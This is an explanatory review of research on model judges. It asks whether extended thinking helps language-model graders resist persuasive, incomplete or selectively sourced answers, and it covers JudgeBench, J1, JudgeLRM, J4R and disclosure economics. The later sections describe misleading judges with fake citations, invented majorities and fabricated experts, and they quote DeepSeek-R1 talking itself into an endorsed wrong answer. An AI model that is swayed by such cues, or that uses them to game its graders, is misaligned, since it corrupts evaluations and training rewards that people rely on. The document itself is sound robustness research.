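# Reasoning models as judges: whether extended thinking protects against persuasive, incomplete and selectively sourced answers

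## Model judges, thinking before the verdict, and answers that mislead without lying

A model judge is a language model that grades text, usually answers from other language models. The practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and because models now write far more than people could read. A judge either scores a single answer or picks the better of two.

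*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the judge as a function. A scoring judge takes an instruction I, a question Q and a response R, and returns a number, y = LLM(I, Q, R). A comparing judge takes two responses and returns a preference, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). Scores are less reliable than comparisons because, without a reference answer, the judge has no fixed standard. Comparison also exposes some omissions. If one answer about a drug mentions a side effect and the other does not, the difference is in the text the judge reads. A judge that reads only the second answer has to think of the side effect unprompted.

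Benchmarks use these verdicts to rank models, and developers use them as rewards in training, where a mistake compounds because a model rewarded for a trick will use it more. Companies also use judges to check the quality of finished work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that read the transcript of a medical consultation and flag problems in the note another model drafted from it. In fact-checking, a judge reads the collected evidence and gives a verdict on a claim.

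Many model judges now produce reasoning text before their verdict, which is called thinking or extended thinking. Developers train reasoning models to think at length before answering; early examples are OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025). The thinking budget is the amount of thinking a user allows or requests, set as a token limit or an effort level. A few research groups have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about verdicts in particular, producing trained thinking judges such as J1 and JudgeLRM.

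Thinking before the verdict should help when the judge can work out the answer itself, because it can then tell which of two responses is wrong. Ye and colleagues tried a crude version of this on ordinary models, telling each to solve the question step by step before comparing the two responses. Most became more accurate, with gains ranging from 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo to 7% for GLM-4. It is much less clear how thinking should help a judge when the problem with an answer is something it leaves out.

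### Three ways to mislead a judge

An answer can be persuasive but wrong. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a response claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites a specific page of a nonexistent book on advanced algorithms. The citation makes the answer look scholarly, but the error is in the text, so a judge that checks the arithmetic will find it.

An answer can also be true but incomplete. A clinical note might correctly record a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and prescription but leave out the penicillin allergy the patient mentioned on the phone. A judge can confirm every line of the note against the transcript and still pass it. Fox and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, an omission of relevant information, from a commission, which is false or altered content in the answer.

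Finally, an answer can rest on selected evidence, meaning true evidence chosen because it favours one conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) discusses the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence on file refutes the claim for healthy people but qualifies this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An answer that cited only the evidence about these patients would report it accurately but still mislead the reader.

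Selecting evidence is a kind of omission, but a judge can infer more from it than from an accidental omission. The missing allergy is probably an accident, so the judge cannot tell from the note whether the patient has one and must check the transcript. But a writer arguing for a conclusion leaves things out for a reason. A judge who knows that reason can treat the gap as evidence, even without seeing what was left out.

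### Silence as bad news

Economists worked out the logic of such gaps around 1980. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids it or because the buyer can test each claim. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom asks what the buyer should infer from what the salesman leaves out.

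Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product is a 10 will say so, so a buyer who hears nothing can rule out 10 and will pay only for the average of what remains. The salesman with a 9 is then better off speaking up, followed by the salesman with an 8, and so on until the buyer can infer that a silent salesman has a 1. Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so any vaguer report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, and estimates that are never too low and right on average cannot be too high either. The buyer therefore values the product as if the salesman had revealed everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

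The result depends on a strong assumption. As Milgrom points out, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A judge reading an essay with three citations can rarely do that. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies the case where the reader can check neither whether the sender left data out nor how much data the sender had. The sender's best strategy is then roughly to claim something better than the truth and show evidence that looks as it would if the claim were true. Because that evidence has no obvious gap, the reader can no longer tell from the sender's silence that something is missing.

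The theory also includes the opposite kind of reader. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) defines a receiver's "naive belief" as what the receiver would conclude from the disclosed experiments on the assumption that the sender disclosed every experiment run. Such a receiver interprets the disclosed experiments correctly but overlooks that the sender may have selected which ones to disclose.

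Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, build their model around a receiver of this type, and one of their examples shows that hearing both sides can still mislead such a receiver. One observation in five equals 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. An advocate for a high number shows real 9s, and an advocate for a low number shows an equal number of real 4s. The naive receiver averages what is shown and gets 6.5.

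The distinction between these two readers also applies to model judges. A naive judge treats the evidence it sees as if nobody had selected it, while a sceptical judge allows for how the evidence was selected and considers what is missing.

### Ten studies, three on show

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before any evidence comes in. Ten teams study it, and each study comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. A writer who wants readers to believe the claim has room for three studies, and shows three favourable ones whenever at least three exist.

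The naive judge sees three favourable studies. Each is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds come to 1.75³, or 5.36 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84.

The sceptical judge knows that ten teams ran studies and how the writer picks among them, so this judge learns only that at least three of the ten came out favourable. That has probability 0.998 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the probability is still 0.833, because ten attempts at a 40% chance will usually produce at least three successes. The odds are 0.998/0.833, or about 1.2 to 1, so the three genuine studies raise the judge's probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.55.

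Everything turns on the number of studies in the drawer:

| Studies run | Chance of at least three favourable, claim true | Same, claim false | Sceptical judge's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.064 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.833 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

If only three studies were run, nothing is hidden and the naive judge is right. If twenty were run, the three shown have no value as evidence. A judge that does not know the number has to average over the possibilities, so if three and ten seem equally likely, the answer is 0.60. Dai and colleagues find that this uncertainty is crucial in their model too. When the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments a sender could have run, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many and disclosing them all.

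It also matters why the writer showed only three studies. The writer above had no room for more, as in Milgrom's second sales game, where the buyer can take in only k of the N observations. The salesman then shows the k best, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the writer could have shown all the favourable studies and still produced only three, the sceptical judge should count the other seven as unfavourable. Each unfavourable result halves the odds (0.3/0.6), and the probability drops to 0.04. How much a judge should discount a one-sided answer therefore depends on what evidence the writer had and what the writer could have shown, so no fixed discount works for every such answer.

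With more time to think, the naive judge can reread the three studies, confirm that they exist, check their methods and redo the multiplication. If the studies are sound, it will get 0.84 again, perhaps with more confidence, unless it also considers the other seven.

Something similar happens with people. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that many receivers in a disclosure game were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Enke (2020) asked why in *What You See Is All There Is*. Participants estimated the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and a computer then showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess. They knew this rule, so they could work out that after a guess of "above", a hidden number was 70 on average. In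 one round, the screen showed 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The correct estimate was (520 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Participants who saw the two 70s on screen estimated 109.8 on average, compared with 119.4 for those who had to infer them.

Enke then made the visible numbers harder to add up while keeping every hidden number at 70. People spent longer on the task and neglected the hidden numbers more. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect* (Enke, 2017), an earlier abstract, attributes the error to "deliberate and confidently executed calculations" rather than haste. Slower participants did neglect the hidden numbers slightly less, but Enke estimates that going from complete neglect to a correct answer would take about four extra minutes per task,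 and people were spending 48 seconds.

A language model might consider that evidence has been withheld where a student in a laboratory does not. Large models can fairly clearly do the naive judge's part of the job, which is to update on the evidence they are shown. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical London criminal trials piece by piece. The larger models' beliefs about guilt tracked Bayes' rule moderately well without any instruction to follow it. But the models eventually saw all the evidence in each case, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a prosecutor who withheld some.

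### Measuring whether a judge was misled

Experiments on judges report several different numbers, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

The robustness rate is the share of a judge's verdicts that stay the same after an experimenter adds a misleading feature such as a fake citation. Ye and colleagues run the judge on each item before and after the change and count the matches, so 180 matches in 200 items give a rate of 0.90. The rate does not measure whether the verdicts were right. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would score 1.0 against fake citations but, with the answers in random order, would be right only half the time. Changing a wrong verdict to a right one also lowers the rate.

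Judges also change their verdicts when the question stays the same, so the rate needs a baseline. Ye and colleagues measured one by asking the same question twice. On their preference data, GPT-4-Turbo repeated its verdict 85.6% of the time, and its robustness rate against fake citations was 0.846, so the citations had almost no effect beyond its usual inconsistency. ChatGPT repeated its verdict 90.6% of the time but had a robustness rate of 0.662, which shows that the citations swayed it.

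Paired discrimination tests whether a judge can tell a flawed text from a sound one. The experimenter takes a sound text, makes a second version with one flaw, has the judge score both, and counts how often the flawed version scores lower, with ties counted as half. Suppose the flawed version scores lower in 30 of 100 pairs, ties in 50, and scores higher in 20. Paired discrimination is then (30 + 25)/100 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Fox and colleagues stress that this measures an upper limit on how well the judge can do in practice, since nobody using a judge in practice has the sound version for comparison.

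In practice, a judge receives one text at a time and either flags it or lets it through. Its operating point consists of two rates that mean little separately: the detection rate is the share of flawed texts it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts it flags. A judge that flags 40 of 100 flawed texts and 10 of 100 sound ones has a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

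To see why, suppose a judge scores notes from 0 to 10 but cannot tell flawed notes from sound ones. In a set of 100 flawed notes and 100 sound ones, 15 of each kind score 7 or less, and 45 of each kind score 8 or less. If the judge flags every note that scores 7 or less, it catches 15% of the flawed notes and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones. Raising the threshold to 8 triples both rates to 45%, even though the judge is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

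Fox and colleagues found something similar in a real judge. They gave it 300 medical texts that physicians had labelled, 156 with an error and 144 without, and tested two prompts. One asked the judge to check for accuracy, and the other was identical except that it also asked about completeness. Adding completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%, so the judge caught 14 more errors but wrongly flagged 29 more sound texts. None of the texts contained omissions for the completeness check to find.

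To check whether the judge had become better at telling flawed texts from sound ones, Fox and colleagues used the area under the curve, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen flawed text as worse than a randomly chosen sound one. It was 0.80 with one prompt and 0.81 with the other. With the threshold set so that each prompt produced 10% false alarms, the judge detected the same share of errors with both, to three decimal places.

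A lower threshold for flagging flaws can still be useful. A hospital, for example, may prefer thirty needless alerts to one missed allergy. But the threshold can be lowered without extended thinking. An experiment that reports only that a judge caught more flaws when allowed to think has not shown that thinking improved its judgment, because the judge may also have found more faults in sound answers.

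## Judges trained to think: o1 on JudgeBench, J1 and JudgeLRM

Pairwise tests avoid the threshold problem because a judge that has to pick the better of two answers gains nothing by being harsher on both. JudgeBench, released in October 2024, was the first pairwise test to make thinking look like the way to build better judges.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected hard questions with known answers, including university-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. From these they made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The answers in a pair share a style because the same model wrote both. Right and wrong answers also have almost the same average length (562 and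 561 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write), so preferring the longer or smoother answer doesn't help a judge.

The judge reads each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. GPT-4o scored 50.86% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict. That is better than random guessing, although Tan and colleagues say it is not. A judge that tossed a coin at each reading would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

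A second prompt told GPT-4o to answer the question itself before analysing the two responses. This raised its score to 56.57%, with 20 more pairs judged correctly. With the same prompt, o1-preview scored 75.43%, o1-mini 65.71%, DeepSeek-R1 73.14% and o3-mini, at its high effort setting, 80.86%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later measured 83.71% for the full version of o1 in *J4R*. Tan and colleagues concluded that using more computation during judging was a promising approach.

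The gap between GPT-4o and o1 may have causes other than thinking time, since the two models were also trained differently. Scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by about 8 points on pairs GPT-4o had written, but GPT-4o won by about 9 on pairs Claude had written. A model has particular trouble telling its own right answers from its own wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the problems directly, and found that each model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy as a solver. GPT-4o solved 54.57% correctly and judged 56.57% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.57% and judged 64.29% correctly. So o1 may be a better judge here mainly because it is better at mathematics, logic and code.

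### J1: making every prompt checkable

If thinking helps a judge, developers can try to train the thinking directly. J1, a method Meta introduced in 2025, does this with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and training makes outputs with correct verdicts more likely. This requires knowing which verdict is correct, but most chatbot requests have no answer key.

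*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by building pairs in which one answer is worse by construction. For mathematics problems, the developers sample many answers and sort them by whether the final result is right. For ordinary chat requests, they have a model rewrite the request into a similar but different one and then answer the altered version. For example, a request for a week of vegetarian dinners for four might become a request for a week of vegetarian lunches for one. Even an excellent lunch menu should lose to a proper dinner menu as a reply to the original request. Both methods produce judging tasks with a known right verdict, and J1 needed only 22,000 such pairs.

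The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each pair the model writes several complete outputs, five in J1's original runs. A right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then compares each reward Rᵢ with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three of the five verdicts are right, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right output gets +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. Every token in an output, including the reasoning, gets that output's value. If all five verdicts are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. The developers also tried penalising wrong verdicts and rewarding correct formatting, but neither gave a consistent improvement.

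To counter order effects, J1 trains on each pair in both orders, and one variant rewards the judge only when its verdict is right both ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, this variant cut the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped from 36.8% to 28.7%, but accuracy in either single order stayed at about 58%.

J1 also comes in a pointwise version, which reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Nobody knows the true score of an answer, so the model is rewarded only for giving the better answer of a pair the higher score. The order of the answers can't bias this judge, though it can give both the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge both ways and tested it on a benchmark of right and wrong answers. It was correct on 70.6% of pairs when it scored answers separately and on 67.0% when it compared them, where a comparison counted as correct only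 if the model chose the right answer in both orders.

That difference comes from the scoring rule, since the two judges are equally good at telling the answers apart. The pointwise judge tied on 10.5% of pairs, and counting each tie as half a correct answer gives it a paired discrimination of about 0.76. The pairwise judge was right 76.8% of the time with the answers in one order and 76.2% with the order reversed.

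In the 2026 update, results on two of the five benchmarks and the average over all five show where the training helped. FollowBench tests whether an answer meets the specific constraints in a request.

| Judge | JudgeBench | FollowBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | 46.0 | 54.6 | 67.4 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 60.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
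| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 70.8 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 71.4 | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| o1-mini | 64.2 | 62.9 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 78.4 |
| o3 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 77.4 |

J1 training added 11.4 points on JudgeBench to a Llama model that did not already think at length. Copying R1's general reasoning style into a Llama model of the same size left it slightly below the original. Qwen3-32B, which already thinks, gained only 0.6 points from J1 training, so a good reasoning model already seems to have most of what this training can teach about hard right-or-wrong questions. The same Qwen model gained 7.1 points on FollowBench, which fits how J1 generates its losing chat answers, by responding to a slightly altered request.

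Longer reasoning does not explain these gains. During training, the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens, and that of the pointwise judge at 300 to 400. When the developers added a bonus for more varied output, the model wrote longer but more repetitive text, and its JudgeBench score fell from 42.0 to 39.4. No run varied only the length of the reasoning, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length.

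In their thoughts, J1 models list criteria for a good answer, write a reference answer, compare the responses with it and sometimes revise their first assessment. The original prompt asked for the criteria and, "when helpful", a reference answer, so the models did not have to learn those habits through reinforcement learning. The prompt did not ask them to reconsider their first assessment. The prompt that Whitehouse and colleagues show in 2026 only tells the model to reason before scoring.

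### JudgeLRM: learning from another judge's scores

JudgeLRM, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning with a different target, GPT-4's judgments. Its models score both answers in a pair, and the training data include GPT-4's scores for the same answers. One part of the reward depends on format, meaning whether the reasoning and the two scores are in their proper places. The other part depends on agreement with GPT-4, including which answer should win and how the scores compare. Removing the score term lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's result by about one point on PandaLM, a test set of human verdicts.

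JudgeLRM's developers report that the 3B and 4B models beat GPT-4, and that the 7B, 8B and 14B models beat DeepSeek-R1 by more than two points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The lead over R1 depends on the test. On PandaLM with ties excluded, JudgeLRM-7B scored 83.5, R1 scored 83.4 and JudgeLRM-3B scored 82.7. Qwen models of the same two sizes without JudgeLRM's training scored about 74.

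The developers' main argument is that judging needs reasoning, and that reinforcement learning therefore beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates finished judgments. They had a model rate how much reasoning each PandaLM item demanded and compared two 7B judges across five kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Items needing reasoning | Untrained F1 | Fine-tuned F1 | JudgeLRM F1 | Gain over fine-tuned |
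|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 2.3 |
| Everyday utilities | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 4.5 |

A straight line fitted to these five points has a slope of 0.20, so ten more percentage points of reasoning-heavy items are associated with about two more points of F1. The correlation is 0.98, but it is based on only five points.

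The pattern also depends on which model JudgeLRM is compared with. Against the untrained model, it gained 15.2 points on office requests and 16.4 on search, but only 7.9 on everyday utilities and 10.1 on entertainment. Fine-tuning did worst on the reasoning-heavy requests, which left JudgeLRM more room to improve on it there. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning is the better training method for such requests, but it doesn't show that JudgeLRM's thinking helps most on the requests that need the most reasoning.

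JudgeLRM-7B did much worse in outside testing. Xu and colleagues ran it on JudgeBench, where it scored 33.71%, below the 38.86% of an untrained Qwen model of the same size. On their own larger benchmark of reasoning problems, it scored 11.87%. These scores probably understate its judgment because it had systematic trouble producing verdicts in the required format, but that problem also makes it of little use as a judge.

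### J4R: the same verdict in either order

Xu and colleagues built the judge J4R after noticing that judges trained by reinforcement learning still changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, especially on hard problems. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or minus 0.5 for a formatting mistake. They compare outputs in a new way.

If a judge always picks the first answer, all its outputs earn full marks when the right answer comes first and fail when it comes second. GRPO compares outputs only within one ordering, where they all have the same score, so it provides no training signal. J4R takes 16 outputs from each ordering and adds a second comparison across all 32. In that comparison, half the outputs score above average and half below, so training pushes the judge away from choosing by position.

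This training raised an existing 7B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 49.14% to 56.86%. It also raised the share of pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both presentation orders from 68.86% to 81.14%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data reached 52.00% and 73.43%.

J4R is a better judge than the one it started from, but some of its added consistency comes from being wrong both times. The share of pairs on which its verdict flipped fell by 12.3 points, while the share it got right both times rose by 7.7 points and the share it got wrong both times rose by 4.6 points.

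### What the rewards leave untested

None of these training sets or benchmarks includes pairs built to compare a complete answer with an otherwise identical one that is true but incomplete. In JudgeBench, in J4R's training data and in J1's mathematics pairs, the losing answer reaches a wrong result. JudgeLRM's training pairs differ in uncontrolled ways, and GPT-4's scores are the standard for judging them. If those scores did not penalize a missing warning, JudgeLRM was rewarded for not penalizing it either.

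J1's chat pairs come closest to testing whether a judge notices omissions. An answer to an altered request will sometimes leave out something the original asked for, and FollowBench also penalises answers that ignore part of a request. But in those cases the request mentions the missing item, so the judge can use it as a checklist. For example, a judge can see that an answer should cover side effects when the user asks for a drug's benefits and side effects, but has to infer this when the user asks only whether the drug is safe.

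One of JudgeLRM's published examples shows that a judge may not need to notice what an answer leaves out to pick the better of two. The task was to write study notes on the history of the United States. The first response repeated vague phrases about a "tumultuous" past. The second listed fourteen dated events, all true, from independence in 1776 to the 21st Amendment in 1933. JudgeLRM-7B gave the first a 2 and the second a 9. The second was clearly better, and the human annotators agreed. But it omits both world wars and the civil rights movement, so a student relying on those notes would have a serious gap.

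The rewards also depend only on the verdict. GRPO can therefore reinforce a thought that misses an omission and discourage one that identifies it, depending on whether the verdict that follows matches the label. This matters because judges can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared model judges with clinicians on the completeness of medical chatbot answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% they gave entirely different concerns. The paper proposes training judges to match experts' reasons as well as their verdicts.

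Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can make a judge worse at other tasks. On a test of long answers to open-ended questions, where completeness presumably matters more, J4R scored 67.69%, compared with 70.00% for the judge it started from. The drop is small, and when Xu and colleagues gave the same training to a weaker model, its score on that test rose from 50.77% to 62.69%. Training on right and wrong answers evidently also helps a weak judge assess answers to open-ended questions.

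So the benchmark gains are good evidence that trained judges are better at finding errors, but almost no evidence either way about whether they are better at noticing omissions or selective evidence. In a mathematics pair, the right verdict never depends on why the writer included one fact and not another, so a sceptical judge gets the same reward as a naive one. JudgeBench answers also don't carry an expert's endorsement, a cue that researchers have tested separately on DeepSeek-R1. A developer who used such a judge to train another model would be relying on it to catch omissions and selective evidence, an ability its own training never tested.

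### When a self-written reference answer helps

The most promising technique for catching omissions is J1's use of a reference answer, which the judge writes itself. Suppose someone asks how to clean mould off bathroom tiles, and an answer gives accurate instructions for using bleach but doesn't warn against mixing it with ammonia. Checking that answer line by line would reveal no errors, but a judge that first writes its own answer will probably include the warning, and can then notice the omission by comparing the two.

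Fox and colleagues found that a similar conversion works for clinical notes, but most of the improvement came from making the judge give a separate verdict on each fact and applying a fixed rule to those verdicts, rather than from the list of facts alone. A judge that writes a good reference in its thoughts but compares it only loosely with the answer may still miss the gap.

The reference can also have the same gap as the answer. That is likely when the judge and the writer are the same model, or similar ones. Imagine that half of all important warnings are familiar to a model, which mentions them 95% of the time, and half are obscure, with a 15% chance of a mention. Overall it includes 55% of warnings. One might expect a second answer from the same model to supply a missing warning about 55% of the time, but most of the missing warnings are obscure ones. The chance is really

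(0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.45 = 0.19

and the reference would expose fewer than one omission in five. Thinking for longer helps only if it brings up warnings that the model would not normally mention.

JudgeBench shows a similar problem, with wrong answers instead of missing facts. GPT-4o gained only 20 pairs when prompted to write its own solution, and it solved only 54.57% of the problems when asked directly, so many of its references were presumably wrong. Reading the candidates first may make the references worse. J1's prompt shows the model both responses before it starts to reason, so a polished answer can influence the reference meant to check it. Writing the reference from the question alone would remove that influence, but it wouldn't fill the gaps in the model's knowledge.

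A judge could instead look things up. *LRBench and Judge-R1* combines reinforcement learning with several rounds of search, and its judge outperformed single-turn judges on medical, legal and academic-review material. A search could turn up the ammonia warning even if the model didn't recall it. But the benchmark labels six principles, including factual consistency, groundedness and helpfulness, and completeness is not one of them, so its results don't measure how often search exposes an omission. A general search also can't find some omitted facts, such as the penicillin allergy mentioned on the phone.

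## DeepSeek-R1 as a judge when an answer carries a majority's or an expert's endorsement

An endorsement shows a judge what other people think of an answer but doesn't change the answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 resists false endorsements better than models that don't think before giving a verdict.

The study compared two pairs of models. The first was R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. The second was Llama 3.3 70B and a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's outputs so that it also thinks before answering. The study also included GPT-4o, without a thinking counterpart. The published example prompt asks for "just the letter" of the better answer, so the ordinary models presumably gave their verdicts with no reasoning.

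The judges evaluated eight sets of 100 items each. Four are preference sets, which pair a better answer with a worse one. Emerton-DPO covers general requests, Orca-DPO academic questions, Py-DPO Python programming and Truthy-DPO factual accuracy. The other four contain ten-option exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology from the MMLU-Pro collection.

The researchers faked a majority by adding a sentence such as "90% of people believe option A is better", always in favour of a wrong answer. They faked an authority by citing an invented reference or expert in support of a wrong answer. They also tried inserting an irrelevant remark and moving the right answer to the first or last place.

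R1's accuracy without any cue varies a lot between these experiments, from 0.76 to 0.95 on chemistry questions, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Only comparisons within one experiment are informative, and small differences mean little.

### A false majority

On the preference sets, the false majority did a great deal of damage:

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy | Mean loss (points) |
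|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.45 | 0.62 → 0.43 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.75 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.35 | 0.85 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.40 | 36.5 |
| Distilled Llama | 0.73 → 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.35 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 7.3 |

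In seven of the eight matched comparisons in Wang and colleagues' own data, the thinking model lost fewer points than its counterpart, which contradicts their claim that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to a majority. The exception is Orca, where the distilled model lost 35 points and plain Llama lost 32. R1's 9-point advantage over V3 on Emerton could be chance, since there are only 100 items, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a 12-point advantage averaged over four sets.

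The claim has nevertheless spread. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), for example, treats it as established that judging biases are "amplified rather than dampened" in stronger reasoning models. The best evidence for the claim here is that GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, lost far less than R1. But GPT-4o differs from R1 in many ways besides thinking, so its result shows only that a judge can resist a majority without extended thinking.

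R1 still did badly on Emerton, where its accuracy fell well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Its robustness rate was 0.62, meaning that 38 of every 100 verdicts changed. Since accuracy fell by 36 points, about 37 of those verdicts went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right.

This deference may have been reasonable. The right answer in a preference set is generally the one people preferred, so a real poll of readers would be excellent evidence. The judge's mistake was to rely on a poll with no source. On exam questions, where popularity matters less, the same kind of sentence lowered the five judges' scores by an average of 4 points in mathematics, 2 in history and psychology, and 0 in chemistry. Among the preference sets, the loss was smallest on Truthy-DPO, which is about factual accuracy.

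Mathematics is the only subject where a false majority clearly reduced R1's accuracy more than V3's. R1 fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and V3 from 0.56 to 0.54. Even with the false majority, R1 was far more accurate than V3 was without it. The history and psychology results are less trustworthy because each reasoning model has the same three figures for both subjects, which looks like a copying error.

### A false expert

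A false expert did more damage on the exam questions:

| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.51 → 0.20 | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.82 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.41 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| Distilled Llama | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.61 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
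| GPT-4o | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.78 |

R1 resisted the expert's endorsement much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a judge can often work out the answer. In history and psychology, which depend more on recall, the two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, and R1 was barely more accurate than V3 to begin with. Thinking seems to protect a judge mainly by giving it its own answer to compare with the one the expert endorsed. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o started only slightly ahead in history and lost no accuracy.

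The distilled model is the clearest case of a thinking judge doing worse. It lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, while plain Llama lost 17 and 6. It also lost more in mathematics, and did better only in chemistry. Perhaps it learned to weigh every consideration, as R1 does, without gaining the knowledge to dismiss a bad one. The experiment can't separate that from other effects of retraining. Retraining had also left the model less accurate than plain Llama in history and psychology even without an expert's endorsement.

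*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports a similar split between subjects in a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. A false consensus lowered its scores most on reasoning questions, while a false authority did the most harm on knowledge questions.

*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested vaguer endorsements, such as "Many experts agree", on ten reasoning models and seven ordinary ones. Without any endorsement, the two groups scored within two points of each other on both chemistry and Truthy-DPO. When a wrong answer was endorsed, the reasoning models averaged 0.55 on chemistry and the ordinary ones 0.42, but on Truthy-DPO the reasoning models averaged 0.44 and the ordinary ones 0.49. R1 scored 0.80 on chemistry to V3's 0.37, but both scored 0.39 on Truthy-DPO.

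### How R1 talks itself round

R1's reasoning is public, so Wang and colleagues could read what it wrote before choosing the endorsed answer. In one example, the question is what a character called Corelli has a passion for. Both answers say music and romance, and the worse one adds that this is evident from the context. R1 first notes that the answers contain the same facts. It then notes that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, "suggesting I'm missing something", and compares the answers again. This time it counts the mention of context as supporting evidence and concludes that the endorsed answer is more comprehensive.

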